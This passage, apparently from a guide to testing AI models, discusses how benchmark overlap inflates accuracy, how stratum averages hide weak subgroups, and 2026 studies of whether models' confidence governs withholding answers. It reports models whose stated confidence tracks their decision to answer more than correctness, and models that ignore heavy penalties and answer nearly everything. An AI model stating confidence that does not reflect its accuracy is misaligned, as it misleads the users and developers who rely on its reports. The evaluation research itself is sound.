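A question about an obscure case may no longer be atypical for a model that has trained on a benchmark containing it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoided this problem by writing 200 new questions and keeping them private. Using only recent judgments would also prevent it, but then even the most important cases would be unfamiliar to the model, and the test would have no typical inputs. New questions about old cases are better, although the model may still have read the judgments.

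Overlap between test cases and a system's sources can greatly raise its measured accuracy. Jiang and colleagues' retriever was right for 23% of patients with ultra-rare diseases in the three independent collections, but for 52% in a collection that researchers connected to the retriever's disease profiles had compiled from published case reports.

A stratum's average can hide a subgroup where the assistant is almost never right. Among patients with ultra-rare diseases, Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right for 18.2% of those whose disease affects one to nine people in a million, but for only 0.4% of those with an even rarer disease.

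Checking subgroups takes more data, because a subgroup that makes up 5% of an 800-question stratum has only 40 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points. Searching many subgroups also produces false alarms. Among 20 subgroups with no real problem, about one will look significantly worse by chance. The tester should name a few likely subgroups in advance, such as older cases or particular courts, and collect extra questions for them. Repeating the whole test with new questions from time to time is also worthwhile, since malware detectors lost accuracy within months.

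### Does confidence decide whether an assistant withholds?

An assistant might report low confidence and still answer. Three studies from 2026 tested how closely the two are connected, and their results differ.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that GPT-4o's confidence, measured before it had the option to withhold an answer, predicted whether it later withheld one much better than the difficulty of the question did. The researchers also changed confidence inside Gemma 3 27B. They recorded its internal activity on 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted the difference between the two while it answered other questions. Gemma withheld 66.5% of its answers at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest.

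That experiment shows the model's internal activity can control withholding, but it doesn't fully isolate confidence. The researchers defined high-confidence questions as those where the model's probability for its best answer was furthest above its probability for withholding, so their adjustment may have directly changed the model's inclination to withhold.

Stated confidence may also reflect the decision to answer more than the chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to give each answer to a user. Numerical ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.20, compared with 0.02 for token probabilities. Some difference would appear even if stated confidence were purely an estimate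 of correctness, because a model that withholds answers below a confidence threshold makes decisions that its confidence predicts well. But after Kumaran removed what stated confidence shared with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted withholding and hardly predicted correctness. So even if an assistant withholds the answers it rates lowest, those may not be the wrong ones.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found almost no connection between the confidence models stated and whether they chose to answer. The researchers told models that a right answer would earn 1 point and that a wrong one would lose up to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models kept answering nearly everything, including very hard exam questions, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding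 made almost no difference. When the researchers decided for them, by applying the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence, every model lost fewer points on the hard exam.

The prompts may explain much of the disagreement. *Causal Evidence* told models that it was "better to be safe than sorry", or gave them the threshold directly, while Wang and colleagues left them to work it out from the penalty. Even when told the threshold, Gemma withheld fewer than 5% of its answers at thresholds below 80% until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the instruction and chose the most effective one. A developer who needs a particular threshold can have software compare the assistant's confidence with it, so that the result doesn't depend on the wording. This requires first checking on labelled questions that the confidence is accurate in every stratum.
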